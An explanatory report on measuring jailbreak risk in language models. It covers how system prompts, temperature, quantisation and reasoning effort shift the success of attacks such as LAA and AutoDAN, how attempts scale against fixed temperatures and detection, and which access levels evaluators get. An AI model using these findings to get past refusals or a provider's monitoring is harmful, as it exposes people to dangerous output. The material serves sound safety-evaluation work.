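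Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, had already used a beta distribution in a similar way. They criticise an older method that fits a straight line to the logarithms of the success rates at different numbers of attempts. Those rates all come from the same responses, so they aren't independent, and some of the lines predicted success rates above 100 per cent. They checked their own predictions against 10,000 attempts per problem on harmful requests, mathematics and programming, and found them the closest to the measured rates.

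They also recommend devoting more of the sample to hard requests. Requests with success probabilities of 25 and 75 per cent will both almost certainly succeed within 50 attempts, so measuring the difference between them wastes attempts. Their procedure makes the next attempt on the request with the fewest successes so far, and breaks ties by choosing the one with the fewest attempts.

A developer may instead want to know whether any of a large number of different requests will get a harmful answer. If the model receives each request once, that probability is

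$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

If each of 100,000 requests has a one-in-100,000 chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63 per cent, though a test of 100 such requests would almost certainly find nothing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast such risks from the ten highest probabilities in a small test. In most experiments they calculated the probabilities of chosen outputs from the model's token probabilities, which takes much less computation than sampling until a rare response appears. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk across 90,000, 86 per cent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. A forecast of 1 per cent could therefore mean a true risk anywhere from 0.1 to 10 per cent, which is precise enough to flag a problem but probably too coarse to compare two temperatures.

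All three methods assume that the test resembles the attack they are meant to predict. Kazdan and colleagues exclude attackers who learn from each refusal and change their next attempt, because the probability of success would then vary between attempts. They also couldn't check probabilities below about one in 10,000. The fitted values apply only to one combination of request set, attack, model and judge, so a tester who changes the temperature has to fit them again.

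Truncation also causes a problem for methods based on a beta distribution. These methods assume that every request has some chance of success, so their predicted success rate always approaches 100 per cent as attempts increase. But top-p or top-k sampling can make a request's true probability of success exactly zero. A predicted rate of 90 per cent after 1,000 attempts could therefore include requests that would never succeed under those settings.

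## Settings other than temperature, and who can change them

Park and colleagues sort the settings that can affect a jailbreak into context, decoding and runtime. Context is all the text before the request, including the system prompt and the earlier conversation. Decoding settings, including temperature, top-p, top-k and the length limit, determine how the software turns token scores into a response. Runtime is how the computer carries out the calculation, including quantisation and the serving software.

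Reasoning effort is a newer setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers. It fits best under decoding, but it also changes the context, because the model computes the scores for its answer from the reasoning it has just written.

Unlike temperature, a system prompt can make a model more likely to comply than to refuse when it was previously more likely to refuse, because context changes the token scores themselves.

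### One attack under several system prompts

Park and colleagues measured this effect on seven open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. They used three existing jailbreaks that need different kinds of access. PAIR needs only the model's outputs, LAA also needs token probabilities, and AutoDAN needs the whole model. The team prepared each attack with the model in its default state, then sent the same input under five system prompts. The temperature was 0 throughout, and each test used 50 requests, so each request accounts for 2 percentage points.

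Each system prompt gave the model one of the "Big Five" personality traits from psychology. The prompt for conscientiousness, for example, described an organised, disciplined and cautious person.

Park and colleagues write the attack success rate as ASR(*m*, *a*, *s*), where *m* is the model, *a* the attack and *s* the state that the context puts the model in. For Llama 2 7B attacked with LAA, the rate is 2 per cent in the default state and 58 per cent in the conscientiousness state. An ordinary jailbreak test measures only the default-state rate. The table gives the success rates, in per cent, for six of the 21 pairs of model and attack.

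| Model and attack | Default | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, LAA | 2 | 14 | 58 | 16 | 10 | 44 |
| Llama 2 7B, AutoDAN | 16 | 16 | 16 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Llama 2 13B, LAA | 14 | 38 | 14 | 18 | 6 | 22 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, LAA | 90 | 82 | 86 | 38 | 52 | 72 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AutoDAN | 54 | 58 | 42 | 36 | 2 | 48 |
| Vicuna 7B, LAA | 96 | 98 | 94 | 96 | 96 | 96 |

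No trait was safe or dangerous in every test. On Llama 2 7B, conscientiousness added 56 percentage points to LAA's success rate but none to AutoDAN's. The team calls its prompts irrelevant to safety, but this is not quite true of the agreeableness prompt, which tells the model to be a "moral compass" and do the right thing. That prompt produced the fall from 54 to 2 per cent.

In 18 of the 21 pairs, at least one personality raised the success rate. Chance alone would give much the same count, so this is little evidence that system prompts tend to weaken a model's safeguards. If the six states had no consistent order, the default would have the highest rate in one pair out of six, and some personality would beat it in the other 17 or 18 pairs (ignoring ties). In nine of the 18, the largest rise was only one or two requests. The largest changes are better evidence, because temperature 0 leaves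 little random variation to explain a jump from 1 success in 50 to 29.

The system prompts had no measurable effect on plain requests. Without a jailbreak, every model refused every harmful request in every state.

### Prompts that people actually use

The team also tested 15 role prompts that users had shared in a public collection, such as "English Tutor" and "Data Analyst". It drew them at random from the 51 that met its criteria and ran them with LAA on the two Llama 2 models. On the 13B model, where the default rate was 14 per cent, "Philosophy Tutor" raised it by 50 percentage points and "Performance Engineer" lowered it by 10. Eleven roles raised the rate, three lowered it and one left it unchanged.

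On the 7B model, all 15 roles raised the rate, from 2 per cent to between 10 and 86 per cent. The risky roles differed between the two models. With "Frontend Developer", the rate was 68 per cent on the 7B model and 6 per cent on the 13B model, so testing that role only on the larger model would greatly understate the risk on the smaller one.

The wording of a prompt matters as well as the role it assigns. Park and colleagues wrote ten paraphrases of each personality prompt and tested them on Llama 2 13B. The traits kept the same order, with openness highest and agreeableness lowest, and trait explained about 73 per cent of the variance between prompts. But the average rate for agreeableness was 18.4 per cent with the paraphrases, against 6 per cent with the original prompt. The default rate was 14 per cent, so the original prompt made the model look safer than usual and the paraphrases made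 it look less safe.

The study's most striking result also depends on the choice of requests. The 50 requests came from AdvBench, and on 520 requests from that collection, conscientiousness again raised LAA's success rate on Llama 2 7B, from 1.5 to 53.9 per cent. On two other collections, JailbreakBench and MaliciousInstruct, the rate was 0 in every state.

Park and colleagues propose a summary number for how much the context matters:

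$$\text{SSI} = 1 - 2\,\text{Std}_{s}\big(\text{ASR}(m,a,s)\big)$$

The State Sensitivity Indicator has the same initials as Larsen's stability index but measures something else. It is calculated from the standard deviation of the success rate across states, with rates written as fractions. A model with the same rate in every state scores 1, and one with a rate of 0 in half the states and 100 per cent in the other half scores 0. Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B have similar default success rates under LAA (88 and 90 per cent) but score 0.881 and 0.621.

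The indicator treats a fall in the success rate as just as bad as a rise. Llama 3.1 scores low because some personalities made it refuse more often, and none raised the success rate above the default. For security, the highest success rate across the tested states is more useful.

### What changes inside the model

To look for a cause, the team recorded Llama 2 13B's hidden state, the list of numbers the model has computed just before it writes its first token. Fifty requests, each in six states, gave 300 examples, which the team labelled by whether LAA succeeded. The team then used logistic regression to find the direction in this space of numbers that best separates successes from failures. In about 97 per cent of random pairs of one success and one failure, the success lay further along this direction.

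A state's average position along the direction also correlated with its success rate, at 0.94. For the 15 role prompts, which the team hadn't used to find the direction, the ranking was right 89 per cent of the time and the correlation fell to 0.61.

The 97 per cent may be too high. Each request appears six times in the data, and the method as described allows copies of the same request to fall in both the training and test sets, so the direction may partly capture which requests are easy. This can't explain the correlation between states, because every state had the same 50 requests. The result is consistent with the idea that a system prompt changes the margin of refusal over compliance, although Park and colleagues say they haven't shown that the direction is a cause.

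### How context interacts with temperature

All these results come from greedy decoding, so the team repeated part of the experiment on Llama 2 7B at higher temperatures. With LAA, the rates for the six states were furthest apart at temperature 0 and moved closer together as the temperature rose. With AutoDAN, they started close together and spread out. PAIR, whose rates never exceeded 18 per cent, showed no clear trend.

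The team suggests that AutoDAN's pattern arises because the attack text tightly constrains greedy responses and sampling loosens the constraint. But the two-token formula used earlier can produce both patterns without any special assumption about the attack. Suppose that refusal leads by 1 point under one system prompt and compliance leads by 1 point under another. At a temperature of 0, the chances of compliance are 0 and 100 per cent. At 1, they are 27 and 73 per cent, so the gap narrows. If refusal instead leads by 4 points under one prompt and by 1 under the other, both chances are 0 at a temperature of 0, but they are 2 and 27 per cent at 1, so a gap appears. A test at temperature 0 can therefore exaggerate the effect of a system prompt or miss it.

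In the same experiment, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 in the default state increased LAA's success rate on Llama 2 7B from 2 to 20 per cent. At temperature 0, the most harmful personality increased the rate to 58 per cent, and the most harmful role increased it to 86 per cent.

It is unclear how far this applies to current products. The models are small, and Llama 2 and Vicuna date from 2023. Five of the seven already had default rates of at least 88 per cent under LAA, which left little room for a rise. A company's system prompt is also likely to be longer than a personality sketch and to include rules about what the model may do. Park and colleagues include conversation history in their definition of a state but varied only system prompts, leaving long conversations, personalisation and tool use to later work.

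### Quantisation

Chan and colleagues ran copies of models whose weights had been quantised, or rounded to fewer bits. Software can also quantise the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for the text so far. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) measured refusals of 320 HarmBench requests when the cache had 16, 8, 4, 3 or 2 bits per number. The table gives the refusal rates for five models as percentages. Its last column gives the percentage of requests refused at 16 bits that got a compliant response at 4 bits.

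| Model | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits | Refusals lost at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | 51.9 | 50.6 | 49.7 | 32.8 | 16.6 | 13.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 72.8 | 72.2 | 73.1 | 71.6 | 13.4 | 0.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.3 | 64.4 | 65.0 | 76.6 | 34.7 | 5.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 35.6 | 33.8 | 33.4 | 32.2 | 18.4 | 20.2 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 37.5 | 36.2 | 38.4 | 35.9 | 6.6 | 15.8 |

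Down to 4 bits, no model's refusal rate moved by more than about 2 points. But many individual responses can change while the rate stays steady. At 4 bits, Mistral complied with 23 of the 114 requests it had refused at 16 bits and refused 16 others that it had answered, so its total refusals fell by only seven, to 107. Llama 3.1 refused more requests at 3 bits than at 16, yet it complied with 12 per cent of the requests it had originally refused.

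At 2 bits, all five models refused far less often. Compression this severe can also garble text, so the refusal rate alone doesn't show how many of the responses that replaced refusals were usable.

*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) reviews earlier audits and finds that quantising the weights made some models safer and others less safe, and that the effect also depended on the method. It points out that none of these audits compared quantisation with an equally large random change to the weights. Without that comparison, nobody can tell whether quantisation itself damages refusals or whether any error of that size would.

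In one medical test, refusal rates depended more on the choice of model than on its precision. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) measured how often five models refused harmful medical requests at three levels of precision. At 16 bits, the rates ranged from 10.2 to 74.9 per cent, a wider gap than quantisation caused in any one model. Meditron-7B, a model without instruction tuning, had the lowest rate, and 4-bit weights reduced it to 7.3 per cent. That drop is more than a quarter of the 16-bit rate, but only about 3 percentage points.

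Serving software can also change labels without quantisation, but the batching effects Kadadekar measured were well under 1 per cent in his main test.

### Reasoning effort and length limits

More reasoning helps when a model would otherwise overlook the harm in a request. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested requests whose harmful purpose became clear only when the model combined several pieces of information. In the shortest context, the share of safe responses was 72 per cent at low reasoning effort, 91 at medium and 92 at high. In most of the unsafe responses at low effort, the model had combined the pieces but hadn't recognised the result as harmful. Nearly all the gain came between low and medium effort, so a test that compared only medium with high would have found almost no improvement.

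Raising the reasoning effort doesn't help against every attack. *Strong but Brittle* (2025) found that it gave OpenAI's open gpt-oss models no additional protection against attacks aimed at the reasoning itself.

A length limit works differently because the model usually doesn't receive it. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, the interface doesn't pass the limit to Claude. The limit therefore can't make a refusal more or less likely, but it can change how much of the response the judge receives. Suppose a response begins with 200 tokens of warnings and then gives instructions. Under JailbreakBench's default limit of 150 tokens, the judge would receive only the warnings. Under HarmBench's limit of 512, it would also receive at least some of the instructions, so the attack success rate could rise even though the model behaved identically.

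Reasoning makes this problem worse. On Claude, the limit covers both the reasoning and the answer, so a low limit can end the response before the answer begins. A tester who raises the effort without raising the limit may record fewer harmful answers only because the model finished fewer answers.

### Who controls each setting

Whether these effects matter to an attacker depends on who can change the setting. A company that builds a chatbot on another firm's model can change only the settings that firm offers to developers, while a company that downloads and runs an open model has full control.

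| Setting | User of a chat product | Developer on a provider's interface | Company running the model | Anyone with open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Indirectly, through saved instructions if offered | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Conversation history | Through their own messages | Mostly | Yes | Yes |
| Temperature, top-p, top-k | Usually not | Depends on the model | Yes | Yes |
| Reasoning effort | Depends on the product | Yes, on models that offer it | Yes | Yes, on models that offer it |
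| Length limit | Usually not | Yes, up to a maximum | Yes | Yes |
| Quantisation, serving software | No | Little or none | Yes | Yes |

The biggest recent change is to developers' control over sampling settings. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature, top-p and requests for token probabilities unless reasoning effort is "none". GPT-6 Astra, the company's most capable model, and GPT-6.1 Sol don't offer "none", so they never support these settings. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do offer it, but a developer who turns off reasoning to use the settings tests a different configuration from the one most customers use.

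Anthropic's interface returns an error if a developer sets temperature, top-p or top-k to anything but its default on Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.7 or a later Opus model. The older Sonnet 4.6 still accepts other values. LiteLLM, a supplier of software for calling many companies' models, documents the same error for temperature and top-p on Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) announce Fable 5.1's successor, Fable 5.2, on 9 November without mentioning the sampling settings.

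Google's models differ in which settings a user can change. Google Cloud gives sample code that sets temperature, top-p, top-k and a seed for Gemini 3.5 Flash. But a post on software developer Vincent Schmalbach's website, citing Google's migration guide, reports that Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite accept requests containing temperature, top-p and top-k but ignore those settings. This is worse for a tester than an error, because someone who requested five temperatures in a safety test of Gemini 3.6 Flash would get five sets of results under the same setting and might conclude that temperature has no effect.

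Developers can still vary other settings, such as reasoning effort. GPT-6 Astra has five levels, from "low" to "max", according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, and Claude Opus 5 has five with the same names. Levels with the same name don't necessarily behave the same way, even within one company, because Anthropic changed the number of tokens behind each level between Opus 4.7 and Opus 5. Opus 5 also reasons by default, whereas Opus 4.8 did not. A tester who changes only the model's name in an old script therefore also changes the reasoning.

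An interface can change which model answers. Opus 5 runs with classifiers that block some cybersecurity requests, and a developer can choose to have Opus 4.8 handle the blocked ones. With that option on, the measured rate reflects the combined behavior of both models and the classifiers.

Providers have also begun to restrict what developers can put in the context. Anthropic rejects requests to recent Opus models if the developer has written the beginning of Claude's reply, a feature that can be misused to bypass refusals in open models. On Fable 5.2, Anthropic also rejects some conversations in which a developer has edited earlier text and then sent back the model's reasoning that followed it. Developers can still write the system prompt, and users of Anthropic's chat product can save instructions for Claude.

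### Are grey-box attacks as realistic as black-box ones?

Chan and colleagues argued in 2024 that public interfaces let users adjust the sampling settings. That fairly described the ChatGPT model they tested, but outsiders can't choose the temperature for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5. The claim still holds for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and any model with open weights, and for GPT-6.1 Terra only when the model doesn't reason.

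Whether an attack is realistic also depends on which setting it needs. LAA relies on token probabilities, so OpenAI's restriction prevents anyone from running it in its original form against Astra. An attack that depends on a particular system prompt is still realistic for a developer, who can write that prompt. It is less realistic for a chat user, who would have to get the same effect through messages or saved instructions. Park and colleagues didn't test whether that works.

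Knowing the system prompt may also help an attacker less than the term "grey-box" suggests. When the team prepared LAA with the personality prompt already in place, the attack worked no better overall than one prepared in the default state, and no success rate differed by more than 12 points. About 80 per cent of the attack texts were identical. The success of this attack depended on the system prompt in force when the model answered, and it made little difference whether the attacker had taken that prompt into account.

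### What a provider gains by fixing the temperature

An attacker who can't change the temperature can still repeat a request. Fixing the setting helps if it increases the number of attempts that the attacker needs. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the number needed for an even chance of at least one answer is

$$K = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln(1-p)}$$

rounded up. The two-token formula supplies *p* for a given lead and temperature. The table compares a provider that fixes the temperature at 1 with one that lets the attacker raise it to 2.

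| Refusal's lead, d | Attempts needed at T = 1 | Attempts needed at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 39 | 6 |
| 10 | 15,268 | 104 |

Fixing the temperature gives almost no protection against a request that the model only narrowly refuses, but a great deal against one that it refuses firmly. Results for real models will differ from these figures, partly because a temperature of 2 can turn the answer into nonsense. Fixing the temperature gives no advantage if the fixed value is at least as high as the maximum callers could choose before.

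Cost alone won't stop an attacker from making the extra attempts. At Fable 5.2's price of $8 per million input tokens, 15,268 requests of 500 tokens each would cost about $61, plus any output. Detection is a bigger obstacle, because sending the same forbidden request thousands of times is easier to notice than sending it a hundred times. In October 2026, Anthropic introduced profiles that let a company identify which of its customers sent each request, so that Anthropic can restrict or ban that customer without cutting off the whole company. A fixed temperature therefore helps most when the provider also watches for repeated requests.

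Another possible benefit, unrelated to refusals, is avoiding a watermark. Anthropic adds one to text from several models and warns that Sonnet 4.6's output may lack it when a developer changes the sampling settings.

Fixing the temperature leaves a larger gap open, because an attacker can still reword the request and a developer can still rewrite the system prompt. Changing the system prompt moved LAA's success rate on Llama 2 7B much more than changing the temperature did. Providers can't fix the system prompt in the same way, because developers need it to build their products.

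Fixing the temperature also limits outside testers, who can no longer use greedy decoding to reduce random variation or check whether a provider chose a safe value. Charnock and colleagues' lowest level of access excludes control of sampling, so it once gave an official evaluator less access than a paying customer. On GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, the two now have equal access because customers have lost that control as well.

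## What black-box, grey-box and white-box tests can each establish

A tester who can't set the temperature can still send a model harmful requests and count how often it refuses. If the model refuses every time, the tester can use the count to put an upper limit on how often it would comply, but that limit falls slowly as the number of responses grows.

### What a clean record rules out

If a model complies with a request with probability $p$ on each attempt, it refuses $n$ independent attempts in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$. A tester who has seen only refusals can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, any value of $p$ that would produce such a record less than 5 per cent of the time. The highest value left comes from solving

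$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a model refuses n times in a row, the 95 per cent upper limit on its compliance rate is about 3/n, where 3 approximates −ln 0.05. After 300 straight refusals, the limit is 1 per cent. The model may be far safer than that, but the test can't show it. A model that complies 1 per cent of the time has a 39 per cent chance of answering at least once in 50 attempts. Lowering the limit to one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 straight refusals.

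The limit's scope depends on how the tester chose the requests. If all 300 responses come from one request, the limit applies only to that request. If they come from 300 requests drawn at random from a larger collection, it applies to the one-shot rate for the collection. A rate of 1 per cent could then mean that one request in 100 always gets an answer.

Greedy decoding breaks the assumption of independence. Three hundred responses to one request at a temperature of 0 are mostly the same response repeated, so they count for little more than one trial. A poor judge also weakens the result, because the test then puts an upper limit only on the rate of compliance that the judge can recognise. The worst judge in Gao's study detected 6 per cent of real successes, so 300 apparent refusals from it would put the upper limit on the true compliance rate at about 17 per cent.

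The limit also holds only for the configuration tested. In the two-token formula, if refusal leads by 6 points, the model answers 0.25 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1, and nearly half of 300-response tests would contain only refusals. At a temperature of 2, it answers the same request 4.7 per cent of the time, well above the 1 per cent limit inferred from such a test.

Casper and colleagues argue that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions. Here the assumptions are that trials are independent, the configuration stays fixed, and future requests resemble the tested ones. An attacker who writes a new kind of request violates the third assumption, and sampling the old requests more times won't help.

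### What token probabilities add

Token probabilities can reveal a compliance token too rare to appear in a sample. But a model can open with an apology and then comply, so the tester needs to consider whole responses.

Lin, Suri and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing*, turn this into a yes-or-no question that they call the jailbreak oracle problem. Given a model $M$, a request $x$, a decoding strategy $D$ and a judge $J$, does a response $r$ exist for which

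$$\Pr\nolimits_D[\,r \mid M, x\,] \ge \tau(|r|) \quad\text{and}\quad J(x,r)=1\,?$$

The first condition sets a minimum likelihood $\tau$ for a response of $|r|$ tokens, and the second requires the judge to call the response harmful. The minimum has to fall with length. If every token in an ordinary response has a probability of 0.9, a particular 200-token response has a probability of about 7 in 10 billion, although there is nothing odd about it. Lin and colleagues therefore set

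$$\tau(n) = \varepsilon \cdot \mathcal{L}_n$$

where $\mathcal{L}_n$ is the expected probability of the first $n$ tokens of a sampled response, which they estimated from harmless requests. The tester chooses $\varepsilon$, the likelihood budget. At $\varepsilon = 1$ a harmful response must be at least as likely as this baseline, and at $\varepsilon = 10^{-4}$ it may be 10,000 times less likely.

A search for such a response may find one, which proves that the answer is yes. It may check every response above the threshold without finding one, in which case the answer is no. Or it may run out of time and leave the question open. Under greedy decoding there is only one possible response, so a single query answers the question.

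Lin and colleagues tested eight open models on 128 harmful requests, with ten minutes of searching per request and a budget of $10^{-4}$. Their discovery rate is the percentage of requests for which the search found a harmful response. For comparison, they drew ordinary samples until the model had processed as many tokens as it had during the search.

| Model, default settings | Ordinary sampling | Oracle search |
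|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 91.4 | 95.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 32.0 | 34.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7 | 24.2 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 14.1 | 16.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10.9 | 13.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 4.7 | 7.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | 3.9 | 7.0 |

On Llama 3.1 8B, sampling missed half of the requests that the search showed to be vulnerable. On Vicuna and Gemma, the search added little because sampling had already found most of the vulnerable requests.

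The success rate depended far more on the decoding strategy than on the budget. With Llama 3.1 8B at its default settings (a temperature of 0.6 and top-p of 0.9), the search succeeded on 12.5 per cent of requests at a budget of 1, 24.2 per cent at $10^{-4}$ and 31.3 per cent at $10^{-8}$. With top-k sampling, it succeeded on more than 90 per cent, whether *k* was 5, 10 or 20.

The difference arises because top-k truncation keeps the same number of tokens at every step, even when the model strongly favors a refusal. It therefore allows many unlikely continuations that lead to a harmful response and that top-p would have excluded.

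These figures measure whether a harmful response exists, so they aren't attack success rates. Lin and colleagues describe a budget of $10^{-4}$ as covering jailbreaks that may appear once in 10,000 responses. That would be true if harmful wordings above the threshold were about as numerous as ordinary ones, but the search stops at the first harmful one it finds, so it doesn't show how many there are. A discovery rate above 90 per cent is therefore compatible with a one-shot success rate close to zero.

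Failures to find a harmful response also need careful interpretation, because a search can run out of time before ruling one out. On Llama 3.1 8B, the search ran out of time on 89 of the 128 requests (69.5 per cent). It found a harmful response for 31, which leaves only 8 for which it ruled one out. On the larger Llama 3.1 70B, it ruled one out for 58 requests.

This matters for one of the paper's more alarming results. Thirty requests looked safe on the 8B model under default settings but became vulnerable under any of the alternatives, which Lin and colleagues take as a sign that safety training has overfitted to the defaults. If both results come from the same run, the ten-minute search reached no verdict on at least 22 of those 30 under the defaults, so most of them looked safe because the search ran out of time.

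The method is useful for checking attacks and defences that researchers have measured only under greedy decoding. Prompts from an attack called TAP succeeded against Qwen 3 on 13.3 per cent of requests with greedy decoding, but the search found harmful responses to 46.9 per cent of the requests. The search was much less successful against a defence called latent adversarial training, finding nothing under the default settings and succeeding on 2.3 per cent of requests with top-k at 5.

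The judge is a weak point because it may mislabel responses. Lin and colleagues chose theirs from several candidates because it gave the highest discovery rate. In a development test on Llama 2, the rate was 70 per cent, against 35 per cent for a word filter, but a high rate doesn't show that the labels are correct. The judge also labelled an average of about 9,700 sequences per request. If it wrongly flagged one in 10,000 at random, it would produce at least one false discovery for about 62 per cent of requests with no harmful response. A person can catch such errors by reading the response that the search returns.

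Lin and colleagues call their system a falsification tool, which gives a lower bound on vulnerability but doesn't prove that a model is safe. The system needs next-token probabilities for many partial responses, which a tester can get from an open model but not from GPT-6 Astra.

### The case for white-box audits

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit, and they list the techniques that each kind of access permits. This condensed version of their table includes "de facto white-box" access, which allows everything except copying the model, and "outside-the-box" information about how the model was developed and deployed.

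| Technique | Black-box | Grey-box | De facto white-box | White-box | Outside-the-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test sets, manual attacks, attacks transferred from other models, searches without gradients | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Attacks guided by sampling probabilities | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gradient-based, hybrid and latent-space attacks | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Interpretability and fine-tuning | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
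| Review of methods, data and source code; tests designed to complement the developer's own | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Copying the parameters | No | No | No | Yes | No |

An auditor can use a gradient to see how a small change to an input or parameter would change the output. Latent-space attacks alter the model's intermediate calculations instead of its input, and interpretability researchers try to work out what those calculations represent.

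Grey-box access differs from black-box access in only one row of the table. This makes it look less useful than it is, because Casper and colleagues chose sampling probabilities as a common example of grey-box access, but their definition also allows an auditor to see some activations.

Their first argument against black-box testing is that there are too many possible inputs to test. Auditors have to guess which ones matter, so they can miss failures that only an unusual input triggers. One example is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that someone has planted in the model to appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. Black-box auditors also can't study the parts of a system separately. If a service refuses a request, they may not know whether the model refused or a filter stopped the response, and an attacker might get past one more easily than the other.

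The larger claim for white-box testing is that it can provide evidence that a failure is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter its users' political views. A black-box auditor can only collect conversations and check them for flattery. A white-box auditor can train a classifier to infer the user's politics from the model's internal state. If the classifier fails, the model probably doesn't represent the user's politics and so has nothing to base the flattery on.

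This evidence is only as good as the classifier, which may be too simple to find information that the model uses. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are imperfect and that nobody knows how to scale a thorough analysis to large models. White-box attacks work best on images, where an attacker can change a pixel slightly, and are harder to apply to text. Some black-box methods do about as well as white-box ones against language models, and prompts written with human help are among the most effective attacks. Full access therefore lets testers search more widely and adds a different kind of evidence, but it doesn't give a guarantee.

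A black-box test matches a real attack on a commercial chatbot better than a white-box test does, because the attacker normally has no access to the weights. A weakness that only a white-box auditor can exploit may therefore never cause harm. A white-box attack rate would be the wrong estimate of how often an attack through the public interface would succeed today.

Attackers can use white-box methods even against a closed model. Casper and colleagues point out that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were developed with full access to an open model and then used on the closed one. Auditors also have limited time, while attackers can keep trying for as long as the model is available. A white-box audit can partly make up for that by finding weaknesses faster. If someone steals the weights or the developer publishes them, attackers have white-box access too.

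### Three levels of access

The table lists what an evaluator would get at each of the three levels that Charnock and colleagues propose (AL1 to AL3). Each level includes everything in the one before.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Queries, versions without safety training, visible reasoning, option to switch filters off | System prompt, available tools, topics in the training data, safeguards in place | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
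| AL2, grey-box | Sampling settings, log-probabilities, fine-tuning, filter responses | Sampling settings in deployment, detailed account of internal test methods | At least 20 business days | Large jumps in capability |
| AL3, white-box | Activations, gradients, logits, customised fine-tuning, the filters themselves | Breakdown of training data, full internal test reports | More than 20 business days | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the result |

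AL1 gives evaluators more access than the term "black-box" suggests. An evaluator who can switch the filters off can tell whether the model or a filter refused, which answers one of Casper and colleagues' complaints. Testing a version without safety training shows what the model could do if a jailbreak worked perfectly.

A short deadline limits what a test can establish, because the evaluator can collect and check fewer responses. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had no more than a week. They suggest that log-probabilities can partly compensate for a short deadline, because estimates that use them have lower variance and so need fewer samples.

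### What the EU Code requires

Charnock and colleagues believe that these levels match the three standards for "appropriate" access in the EU's Code of Practice, and they base this mainly on what companies already do. Several companies give evaluators black-box access before release, which they class as "best practice". Some have offered fine-tuning, log-probabilities or a choice of sampling settings, which they class as "the state of the art". No outside evaluator appears to have tried white-box methods on a closed model, so they class AL3 as "more innovative". They add that following best practice or the state of the art isn't necessarily enough to comply.

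Part of the evidence for AL2 is that OpenAI and Anthropic used to let users control sampling, but both have since removed that control from the public interfaces of their leading models. Unless they still grant it to evaluators privately, it is harder to call such control an established practice, and an interpretation based on that practice could change too.

The main text of the safety chapter in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025; GPAI means general-purpose AI) is less specific than the three levels. Measure 3.2 commits companies to "at least state-of-the-art model evaluations". This fits awkwardly with a scheme in which the lowest acceptable access is below the state of the art, although a state-of-the-art evaluation of some risks might need only black-box access.

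Measure 3.5 is more concrete about access, but it covers monitoring after release. Companies must give enough independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, to its chains of thought and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe to one already assessed. They may provide access through an interface, on their premises, on hardware they supply or by publishing the weights. Charnock and colleagues reason that evaluators testing before release should get the same versions, because the cost and the security risk are similar. That is sensible, but it goes beyond what the measure requires.

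Neither measure mentions temperature, token probabilities or activations. A company could satisfy the wording of Measure 3.5 by offering an interface with a fixed temperature, if that counted as "adequate" access.

The Code is clearer about disclosure. Under Measure 7.3, a company has to tell the EU's AI Office what access it gave evaluators, how it drew out the model's full abilities in each test and how it scored the results. It must also supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. Five samples can illustrate a result but are too few to verify it. Even if all five were refusals, the model could still fail to refuse up to 45 per cent of the time, at 95 per cent confidence.

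As CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out, the Code is voluntary. Companies can show in other ways that they comply with the underlying AI Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's power to enforce the Act's rules on these models, including by demanding access to them, was due to begin on 2 August 2026.

### What deeper access costs

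Developers have reasons to refuse evaluators deeper access. Log-probabilities can reveal confidential details, and Charnock and colleagues warn that activations and gradients could help an evaluator reconstruct some of a model's parameters. If evaluators find ways around the safeguards, their notes would be valuable to an attacker. Evaluators who work for several companies might also accidentally pass one developer's methods to another.

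Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, sort the threats to a remote evaluation by how capable the attacker must be and how deliberate the act is. At one end, someone accidentally posts the key to the evaluation interface in public. At the other, a state uses unknown software flaws to steal the weights. The accidental leak requires no skilled attacker, so it threatens even evaluations that no government would target.

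Giving evaluators access also takes staff time. Someone at the company has to set up the access, supervise it and answer questions, often just before a release, when the same people are busiest. Charnock and colleagues also mention that the model may change during a long evaluation, so the evaluators end up testing a version that the company never releases.

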